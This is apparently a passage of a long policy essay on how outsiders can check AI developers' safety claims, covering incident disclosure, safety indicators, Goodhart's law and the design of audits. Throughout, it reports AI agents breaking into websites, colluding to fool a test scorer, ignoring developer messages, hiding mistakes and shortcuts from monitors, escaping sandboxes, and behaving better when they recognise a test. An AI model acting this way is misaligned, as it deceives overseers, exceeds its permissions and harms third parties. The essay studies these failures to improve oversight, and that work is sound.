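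Nobody was harmed. Both organisations published reports on 13 November. Trajectory described its mistakes in detail, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers get consent beforehand, monitor their agents throughout, and report fully afterwards.

Neely thinks that "the certainty that the other party would publish" disciplined the two organisations. "Certainty" is a strong word for an outside commentator's inference, but the logic is sound. Once Epoch had evidence of the attack, Trajectory could no longer keep the failure secret. It could only decide whether readers would also hear its own account. Hauser's firm would stop censoring then, because censorship would no longer work.

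Trajectory also risked little by being candid. The harm was slight, and a firm that sells careful testing can show its care by examining its own errors in public. A frontier developer does not sell testing, and may have to explain a much worse failure to prosecutors.

OpenAI's record fits Neely's explanation quite well. It disclosed the Hugging Face incident five days after the victim did, and one day after making the connection. It confirmed the wiki episode one day after outside researchers published it, though its leaders had reportedly known for weeks. In the Medicare case, which nobody else had noticed, it took at least 29 days to send an email. The cases also differed in other ways. The Hugging Face incident was by far the most serious of the three, and OpenAI was working through an enormous backlog in August.

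Some of the 19 published cases involve failures that no victim or moderator could have exposed. They include models that tried to hide mistakes during training, and one that wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI's decision to publish these cases is the best evidence that a developer will sometimes disclose failures without being forced to. But attorneys general, journalists and researchers were looking into its conduct at the time, and it said it hoped to influence future standards and regulation. It is unclear whether it would publish as much under less scrutiny.

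Trajectory's agents could not attack Epoch's website without leaving traces that Epoch could find. But if an agent misbehaves entirely inside a developer's own systems, all the traces are there, and only the developer's employees could find them.

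## Whether a measured indicator could do for AI safety what inflation does for central banks

A safety indicator is a number meant to show how safe a developer or its models are. If an independent body tested every new model and published the figure, outsiders would not have to wait for a developer to report its own failures. They could compare the figure with what the developer had promised, as they compare inflation with a 2% target. Several organisations now publish such indicators. They are useful for some purposes, but none has all the properties that make inflation a good test of whether a central bank has kept its promise.

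### What makes inflation usable as a target

Statisticians define inflation in advance by choosing a basket of goods and weighting each by its share of household spending. A statistical agency measures inflation, so the central bank does not assess its own performance. The agency publishes a figure every month, and inflation responds to interest rates, although this can take a year or two.

Inflation is also hard to fake, because anyone can check prices in a shop. When Argentina's government began understating inflation in 2007, private economists collected prices themselves and published rates more than twice the official ones. Finally, people care about inflation itself, so a central bank that brings it down to 2% as promised has delivered part of what they want.

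Central banks learned how much this last property matters when several of them set targets for money supply growth in the 1970s and 1980s. Money growth had moved with inflation, but the public cared about it only as a guide to inflation. Once central banks targeted it, it became a much worse guide, partly because people moved their savings into accounts that the official measure left out. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, had warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers use it for control, which economists call Goodhart's law.

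The rate at which an AI model cheats on invented tasks is useful only as a guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. In this respect it resembles the money supply more than inflation, which people care about for its own sake.

### How often models misbehave in tests

The most developed candidate is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. Each model faces 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

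| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The tracker does well on several of the criteria. Gray Swan, an outside company, defines the measure, applies it to every developer's models, and keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. It also sells private evaluations to developers, which no statistical agency does for a central bank. But it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

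The numbers are much less precise than an inflation rate. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test separates the best models from the worst but does little to rank models with similar scores. The order also depends on what the test measures. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. To combine such results into one figure, someone would have to decide how much weight to give each danger. A price index takes its weights from household spending, but AI safety has no equivalent.

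Even two tests of cheating can disagree. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's measure, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes another benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Small changes in wording can matter even more. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to show its ability at chess, and in all 20 attempts it used a chess program available on the computer. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", Astra used the program in none of five attempts, and lost. The first instruction may have been unclear, in which case the original 100% measured misunderstanding as much as dishonesty.

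Test results respond quickly to what developers do. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported on Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model isolated. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. But Anthropic built the models, ran the tests and published the results, so outsiders have to trust it at every step.

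Governments could take over the measuring, and to some extent they have. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models before release, and the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* promises that it will publish its findings regularly. UK AISI also measures cheating by models, using an automated monitor that reads what they did and why. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. The US standards agency NIST similarly warns that its own cheating figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

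### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies instead of models. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. No company scored above a D for preventing a catastrophe that threatens humanity's survival.

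The Index covers matters that testing a model cannot measure, such as protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling more capable systems. Its grades are easy to understand and come from experts the companies do not employ. But the experts rely largely on what companies publish or tell them, so a company can improve its grade by writing a better policy, even if its behavior does not change. The experts must also decide what counts as an adequate control plan, although nobody has yet had to use one.

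OpenAI shared the top grade seven months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. One incident cannot show that the grade was wrong, just as one crash cannot show that an airline is unsafe. Learning whether C+ companies cause less harm than D companies would require grading many companies over many years, during which the companies, models and grading criteria would all change.

### Incidents per unit of use

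Airlines report accidents per million flights. A similar incident rate for AI would be the closest equivalent to inflation, because people care about incidents, and dividing by use would keep a model from looking dangerous merely because it is popular.

An incident rate depends on what incidents are divided by, and it is hard to say what that should be. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three cases, or one in 47,000. It had overlooked some transcripts, which contained a fourth case, so it widened the search to about 481 million and found no others as serious. Four cases in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is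 about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included a lot of activity in which a break-in was much less likely. Both rates are accurate, so a developer could report whichever suited it.

The count of incidents is no more reliable. It depends on how much a developer looks for and discloses, and it may fall if models become better at hiding what they do. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that let one model detect another's misbehaviour are weakening, so an incident rate based on that kind of monitoring could fall even if models misbehaved more.

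| | Tests of behaviour | Expert grades | Incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined in advance | Mostly, but wording affects results | Partly, since experts use judgement | No agreed unit |
| Measured by someone else | Increasingly | Yes, mostly from companies' own evidence | Usually by the developer |
| Published often | With new models | Once or twice a year | No regular series |
| Responsive to developers' decisions | Yes | Yes, even to new paperwork | Yes, but also to changes in use and monitoring |
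| Hard to fake | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Part of what people care about | No | No | Yes |

The incident rate is the only one of the three indicators that people care about for its own sake, and it is the easiest to manipulate.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, whereas prices do not change when a statistician records them. In one UK AISI evaluation, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. A model can consider this possibility without changing its behaviour, so the figure alone does not show that the results were wrong.

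A simple calculation shows how wrong they could be. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate t in ordinary use, recognises a share r of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Its measured rate is then

(1 − r)t.

If a model misbehaves 25% of the time in ordinary use, but recognizing tests reduces its misbehavior in them by 96%, it will misbehave in only 1% of tests. If recognition has no effect, a measured rate of 1% is accurate. Outsiders therefore need to know how much recognition changes the model's behavior to interpret the measured rate, and there is little evidence on that.

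peralice added a line to one test telling the model that the test measured its behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and covered a single scenario, and an open announcement is a stronger hint than most tests contain. But the result suggests that the older model's score was a better guide to its behaviour, even though the score was worse.

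Anthropic has looked for the same problem inside its models. It reports that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

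Specialists with good access to the models can also disagree about what a measurement shows. In July, Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in a UK AISI hacking test and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models did better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree over whether the newer models had learned to behave better or had noticed they were being tested. Either explanation could also account for the fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox tests.

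Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation. Good behaviour in a test the model has recognised deserves much less weight. Outsiders may therefore again learn mainly from failures, as they do from accidents.

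### When pressure changes what a model shows

A developer that has publicly promised a low score has a reason to train its models towards one. Google discovered a possible effect of such training by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to a model's written reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

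| Over the course of the training run | Change |
|---|---|
| Wording associated with shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone tracking only the wording would have reported a great improvement. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused it to mention them less often.

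The problem is not limited to written reasoning. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that when developers penalise the cheating a monitor detects, a model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their method reduced both detected and undetected cheating in experiments on small models, so this outcome is not inevitable. But outsiders cannot tell from a falling score alone whether a model is cheating less or has become better at avoiding detection.

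Under Goodhart's law, the rate at which AI models cheat could stop tracking the risk of catastrophe once it became a target. Central banks could see when money growth stopped tracking inflation because they also measured inflation, but there is no comparable measure of catastrophic risk that would reveal such a break.

### Whether small failures predict large ones

These indicators all count failures that happen often enough to measure, but the most important promises are about failures that have never happened. Many people assume that the two kinds of failure are linked. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, states this idea, and people in industrial safety have argued over it for almost a century.

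In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Managers inferred that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion. Nobody can check Heinrich's original records, but the general idea has some modern support. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and reported in 2018 that sites with more of the less serious injuries were also more likely to have a death.

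The evidence against the idea comes mostly from disasters whose causes differ from those of more common accidents. Executives were visiting the Deepwater Horizon oil rig to mark seven years without a serious injury to a worker on the day in 2010 when it exploded and killed 11 people. Five years earlier, an explosion had killed 15 people at BP's refinery in Texas City, and an independent panel found that the company had treated a low injury rate as a sign that its processes were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a company's care in preventing one is little evidence of its care in preventing the other. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found in 2000 that large American airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, lower death rates among passengers. Perhaps the safer airlines were more willing to report incidents.

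Yet the best argument for studying near-misses also comes from aviation. In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. Sharing a description of that near-miss might have prevented the crash, even though a count of near-misses would not have predicted it.

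Small failures predict large ones when they share a cause. It is unclear how often they do in AI, but there is some evidence of a shared cause. Hu and colleagues cite research suggesting that models which learn to cheat in training may go on to deceive, attack computer systems or sabotage research. The Hugging Face breach was an attempt to cheat. By Faisal's account, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer of a hacking test. The goal was the same as in Gray Swan's small scenarios, but these agents were capable enough that pursuing it led to a breach.

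Those abilities are also a reason to doubt a fixed ratio. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports UK AISI's warning that the consequences could grow with capability even if the cheating rate stays constant. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes a few cases whose severity approached what an agent would need to set up a minimal copy of itself outside its developer's control. METR thinks the agents it has observed are far from able to keep such a copy running against a determined effort to shut it down. If so, today's failures stay small partly because agents cannot yet do worse, and the next generation may be able to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

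Some catastrophes would have no smaller version that a test for cheating could catch. A model that never cheats might still help a terrorist make a weapon, because it obeys the person using it. Gray Swan measures that danger separately, by how often attackers get past a model's safeguards. A model with a serious hidden aim might also behave perfectly on small tasks, because cheating would risk exposing that aim for little gain.

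### Whether a crude number is better than none

Defenders of published indicators can reply that the price index was crude too. In 1996 a commission appointed by the US Senate concluded that the official index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, but the Federal Reserve still kept inflation low. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out that most public safety data comes from developers. A rough figure from somebody else at least gives buyers something to compare with that data. A business choosing an agent to run its accounts would surely want to know that one model cheats in about 1% of runs and another in more than 60%.

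This reply is convincing about buyers. A steady error does little harm in a price index, because people care about changes in the index and can allow for an error that stays the same. An error that grows as developers try harder to improve the score is much worse. Test recognition and the Google result both point to errors of that kind.

Relying on one indicator can also do harm by drawing effort away from what it doesn't measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an employer rewards only the part of a job it can measure, the employee may neglect the rest, so a weaker reward, or none, can be better. If customers and regulators all watched one cheating rate, a developer might move staff from securing its model weights to lowering that rate. Using several indicators or regularly changing the tests would spread effort more widely, but either would make it harder for outsiders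 to tell whether a developer had kept a simple promise.

A study could settle much of the disagreement. The cheapest version would run the 20 models in Gray Swan's cheating test through simulations of serious misconduct, such as those UK AISI ran in September. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate on the tracker. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the two tests may measure unrelated things. Running the same models through both would help show which, provided the models could not tell they were being tested in either.

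The stronger version would record each model's score at release, and someone other than the developer would then count the serious incidents the model caused, relative to how much people used it. Suppose ten models with good scores cause one incident each per year, and ten with bad scores cause two each. After one year the totals would be about 10 and 20, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. After two years they would be about 20 and 40, a gap that chance would produce about one time in seventy. The researchers would have to adjust for how capable the models were. They would also have to repeat the study once developers knew that the score mattered, because money growth failed as an indicator at that stage.

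If good scores still predicted fewer and milder incidents under those conditions, a developer could reasonably stake its reputation on a good score, at least for harms of the size the study covered. If the scores failed to predict even these harms, there would be little reason to trust them to predict worse ones.

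## Whether outsiders could judge conduct instead of outcomes

Nobody yet knows whether a good score on a safety test predicts fewer serious failures. A developer's reputation could still depend on whether it takes the actions it promised, which outsiders can judge without waiting for an outcome. For example, a developer cannot show that its model will never cause a catastrophe, but it can promise to let a particular reviewer see its test results by a particular date, and the reviewer will know whether it did.

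### Why central banks might choose a policy that people can see

Some central banks try to control inflation by promising a fixed exchange rate, for example against the dollar. Anyone who changes money can see whether the bank is keeping that promise. A promise about the money supply is harder to check, because the published figures also reflect changes in the financial system that the bank did not intend.

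Many economists thought this visibility was an advantage, but Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini remarked in 1994 that they knew of no convincing argument that it was. Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe (2007) tried to provide one in *On the Optimal Choice of a Monetary Policy Instrument*. They call a policy instrument tight if it is closely linked to inflation, so that the bank gets roughly the inflation it aims for, and transparent if the public can see what the bank has done with it.

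In their model, a bank needs a tight instrument, and if it cannot bind itself, it needs a transparent one too. If such a bank controls the money supply, people see inflation but not what the bank intended. To deter cheating, they must distrust the bank whenever inflation is high, so an honest bank sometimes suffers for bad luck, as Green and Porter's honest cartel does. If the bank promises an exchange rate instead, people can see any breach directly. They can threaten a severe response and never have to carry it out, because the bank keeps its word.

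The transparent instrument is therefore better when two instruments are equally tight, and it can be better even when it is somewhat looser. In an earlier example, people noticed half of all breaches and wrongly saw a breach in one honest period out of twenty. The best response in that example left the bank with an average loss of about 5.3. If people could see every breach, the loss would be 0.14 or less. By this arithmetic, which is not in the paper, the bank should prefer the visible policy even if it exposed the country to extra inflation shocks with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If the shocks were much larger, the bank should prefer the policy that people cannot see.

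Atkeson and colleagues rank interest rates above exchange rates, because interest rates are just as visible and a central bank can link them more closely to inflation. They think this ranking fits what countries do. Rich countries mostly use interest rates, while countries with poorly working financial markets have tended to use exchange rates.

### What it helps to be open about

A central bank can be open about its actions, its information or its aims. *What Kind of Transparency?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2015) finds that these kinds of openness have different effects. In the model, the bank privately knows both how economic conditions will affect inflation and what inflation rate it wants. People see its policy before they decide how much inflation to expect.

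If the bank loosens policy, people cannot tell whether it is offsetting a shock, which would leave inflation unchanged, or has decided to tolerate more inflation. The more they suspect the latter, the more their expectations rise, and the less the bank gains by trying to surprise them. The amount by which inflation exceeds the bank's own target is

γS / (S + T)

Here γ is the value the bank puts on extra output, the variance S measures how uncertain people are about economic conditions, and the variance T measures how uncertain they are about the bank's target. The table uses γ = 10 and starts with S and T equal to 1.

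| What people know | Inflation above the bank's target |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 points |
| More about economic conditions (S falls to 0.25) | 2 points |
| More about the bank's target (T falls to 0.25) | 8 points |
| Less about what the bank did (noise with a variance of 1) | 6.7 points |

Openness about the bank's information and actions helps, but openness about its aims makes matters worse. If people feel sure of the bank's target, they attribute every loosening of policy to economic conditions. Their inflation expectations then hardly change, so the bank is more tempted to create surprise inflation. People foresee this, so inflation rises without any gain in output.

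Frankel and Kartik find that a moderate amount of openness about aims, rather than complete secrecy, can be best when they assume that swings in output are harmful. Under that assumption, uncertainty about the target also makes output and inflation less stable.

For an AI developer, the information is what its tests showed, the action is which safeguards it used and when it released the model, and the aim is how much it cares about safety. If the analogy holds, publishing test results and safeguards makes a developer's promises more credible, but convincing everyone of its good intentions may make them less credible, because people who are certain that a developer is cautious will take an early release as a sign that the tests went well. People may have other good reasons to want to know a developer's aims, such as deciding whether to work there, but a mission statement is a poor substitute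 for evidence of what the developer did.

### Which promises an outsider could check

Visibility and tightness can also be used to sort developers' promises. A tight promise here is one that is closely linked to safety.

| Promise | Could an outsider tell if the developer broke it? | How closely is it linked to safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk report by a stated date | Yes, at once | Loosely, since a poor report also counts |
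| Give a named reviewer access | The reviewer could | Depends on what the reviewer may see and publish |
| Halt above a stated threshold | Only if people agree that the model has crossed it | Closely, if the threshold is well chosen |
| Keep risk low | Perhaps never | It is the aim itself |

The promises that are easiest to check tend to do the least for safety. For example, Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, with information no more than 30 days old. Anthropic published the second report on 14 August 2026, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That was less than six months after the policy took effect. METR calls the models in the report "July 15th models", which suggests the information was exactly 30 days old.

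The same report disclosed a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed for eleven months. A developer can therefore publish its reports on time while its safeguards are failing. Outsiders may have learned of the gap, though, only because Anthropic had to publish the report.

A threshold is much harder to judge. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the work. To apply the second test, someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

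Anthropic also has an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed it, and agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low. The reviewers had seen a private version of the risk report and a lot of other non-public data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence still had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain. If people with that much access cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the public is unlikely to catch a developer that crosses one and carries on.

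A promise to keep risk low is even harder to check. Between February and August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Outsiders could see that the wording had changed, but they couldn't tell how much the risk had changed or whether either rating was right.

### What reviewers may see and publish

Outside review is the most promising compromise in the table because a reviewer can look at things the public cannot, though how much it helps depends on the terms of the review.

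Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not properly assess its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and people within the company's governance judge how much the redactions matter. The requirement therefore depends on internal judgements of the kind that most need outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

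When a review is mandatory, the rules are fairly strong. The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must say whether they disagree with Anthropic's claims and whether its redactions were reasonable. They may also criticise its conduct during the review, as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

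Anthropic has also let METR review its reports on other terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

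A verdict of "low risk" is much less comforting if the model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, since the next model may be.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers without those examples could not have corrected for this.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it did neither. The reviewers say its comments led to small changes but did not alter their conclusions.

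Newer arrangements go further. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

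OpenAI announced its own programme a month later. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a narrower arrangement, in which staff from four organisations will become "embedded assessors" with access to some internal models and training processes. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance.

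OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors may ask to speak to other employees. This is reasonable for a pilot, but an employee with a safety concern may not want the company to know who raised it.

The US government has obtained a promise that covers more companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also supposed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. The December deadline makes it easy to check whether the companies have hired auditors. But the promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

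An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law of this kind. Developers cannot drop this requirement as they could a voluntary commitment, but they may release many models before the first audit is due.

### Following the procedure without being safe

Anthropic also promises in its policy that a third party will check, roughly once a year, whether the company has followed its main procedures. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a developer could pass it by holding every meeting and publishing every report on time, even if the reports were wrong.

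An auditor who checks only whether a company published a risk report will not learn whether the report supports its claims. Anthropic published its February 2026 report as planned, and argued in it that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

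The best defence of procedural checks is that they produce evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains California's SB 53 in these terms. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions and gives public bodies the power to verify it. Later laws can then draw on what everyone has learned.

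This is a good reason to start checking conduct, but it doesn't show that a developer that passes is safe. Singer and colleagues seem to accept this, since they say that SB 53 should not be the last step and that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

Outside checks can also improve conduct before the outsider finds anything. For example, Anthropic was collecting transcripts to share with METR when it noticed the ones its first search for break-ins had missed. It might have found them anyway, but preparing for a reviewer seems to have made it look again at its own records. A purely procedural duty to hand over records can therefore help with safety, provided the records matter.

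Easily checked steps may also crowd out more useful ones, much as employees in Holmström and Milgrom's model neglect work that nobody measures. A company that must hire an auditor by 31 December may choose an available auditor over a better one. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who warns that outside evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise". To prevent this, she wants measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems evaluators find.

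It is unclear how much crowding out occurs inside AI companies. Karnofsky's worry that Anthropic's policy drew attention away from duller security work is one insider's impression. But the risk is a reason to choose visible promises by how much they improve safety. A promise to fix a serious fault within 60 days of a reviewer reporting it would be nearly as easy to check as a promise to hire the reviewer, and would probably do more good.

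Some critics think it is too soon for outsiders to check developers' conduct. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed rules on what counts as revenue or debt. By contrast, Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI developers do not make structured, standard claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. An auditor can establish that a developer ran a test, but may have no agreed basis for saying it was the right test.

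### When the reviewer depends on the developer

Frontier developers mostly choose their own reviewers and can revoke the reviewers' access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and too short of staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Some of the evidence comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

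Anthropic's policy does address conflicts of interest. Reviewers and their managers may not have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. The policy also says reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. But it doesn't mention ordinary friendships, which are hard to avoid in a field this small. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

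Giving reviewers a desk inside the company makes it harder for them to judge its conduct. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. But he also said that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since nobody can make sense of a million files without help. Close contact with staff therefore helps auditors learn where to look, but also makes them reluctant to report what they find. OpenAI's restrictions may limit these friendships, but they also limit what reviewers can learn from staff.

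METR has at least been willing to criticise Anthropic publicly. It said in February's review that the company had not made its case, and said something similar in October, when Anthropic could have blocked publication. This is real evidence of independence, but when a developer has a veto, outsiders see only the reviews it allowed and cannot tell how representative those are. Removing the veto was therefore an important change, even if Anthropic never used it.

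An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are chosen and paid strongly affects how accurately they report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution as just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

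A government could copy most of this for AI. It could charge developers a fee, use the money to pay auditors, and choose which developer each one audits. Random assignment would be difficult while so few organisations can do the work. Repeating the measurements would also be harder, because a model may give different answers to different people. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an auditor using an employee's login might see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

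### Secrets that only the auditor has seen

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. A full account of a company's security would help thieves, and details of its training methods would help its rivals. Anthropic's answer is to show the evidence to reviewers and let them publish their conclusions. The public then has to trust the reviewers instead of the company.

In November, Anthropic removed from METR's assessment of automated research most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they cannot check whether METR weighed it correctly.

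Outsiders don't always face this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. When the same reviewer examines several developers, readers can also compare its verdicts, and the reviewer depends less on any one developer for access.

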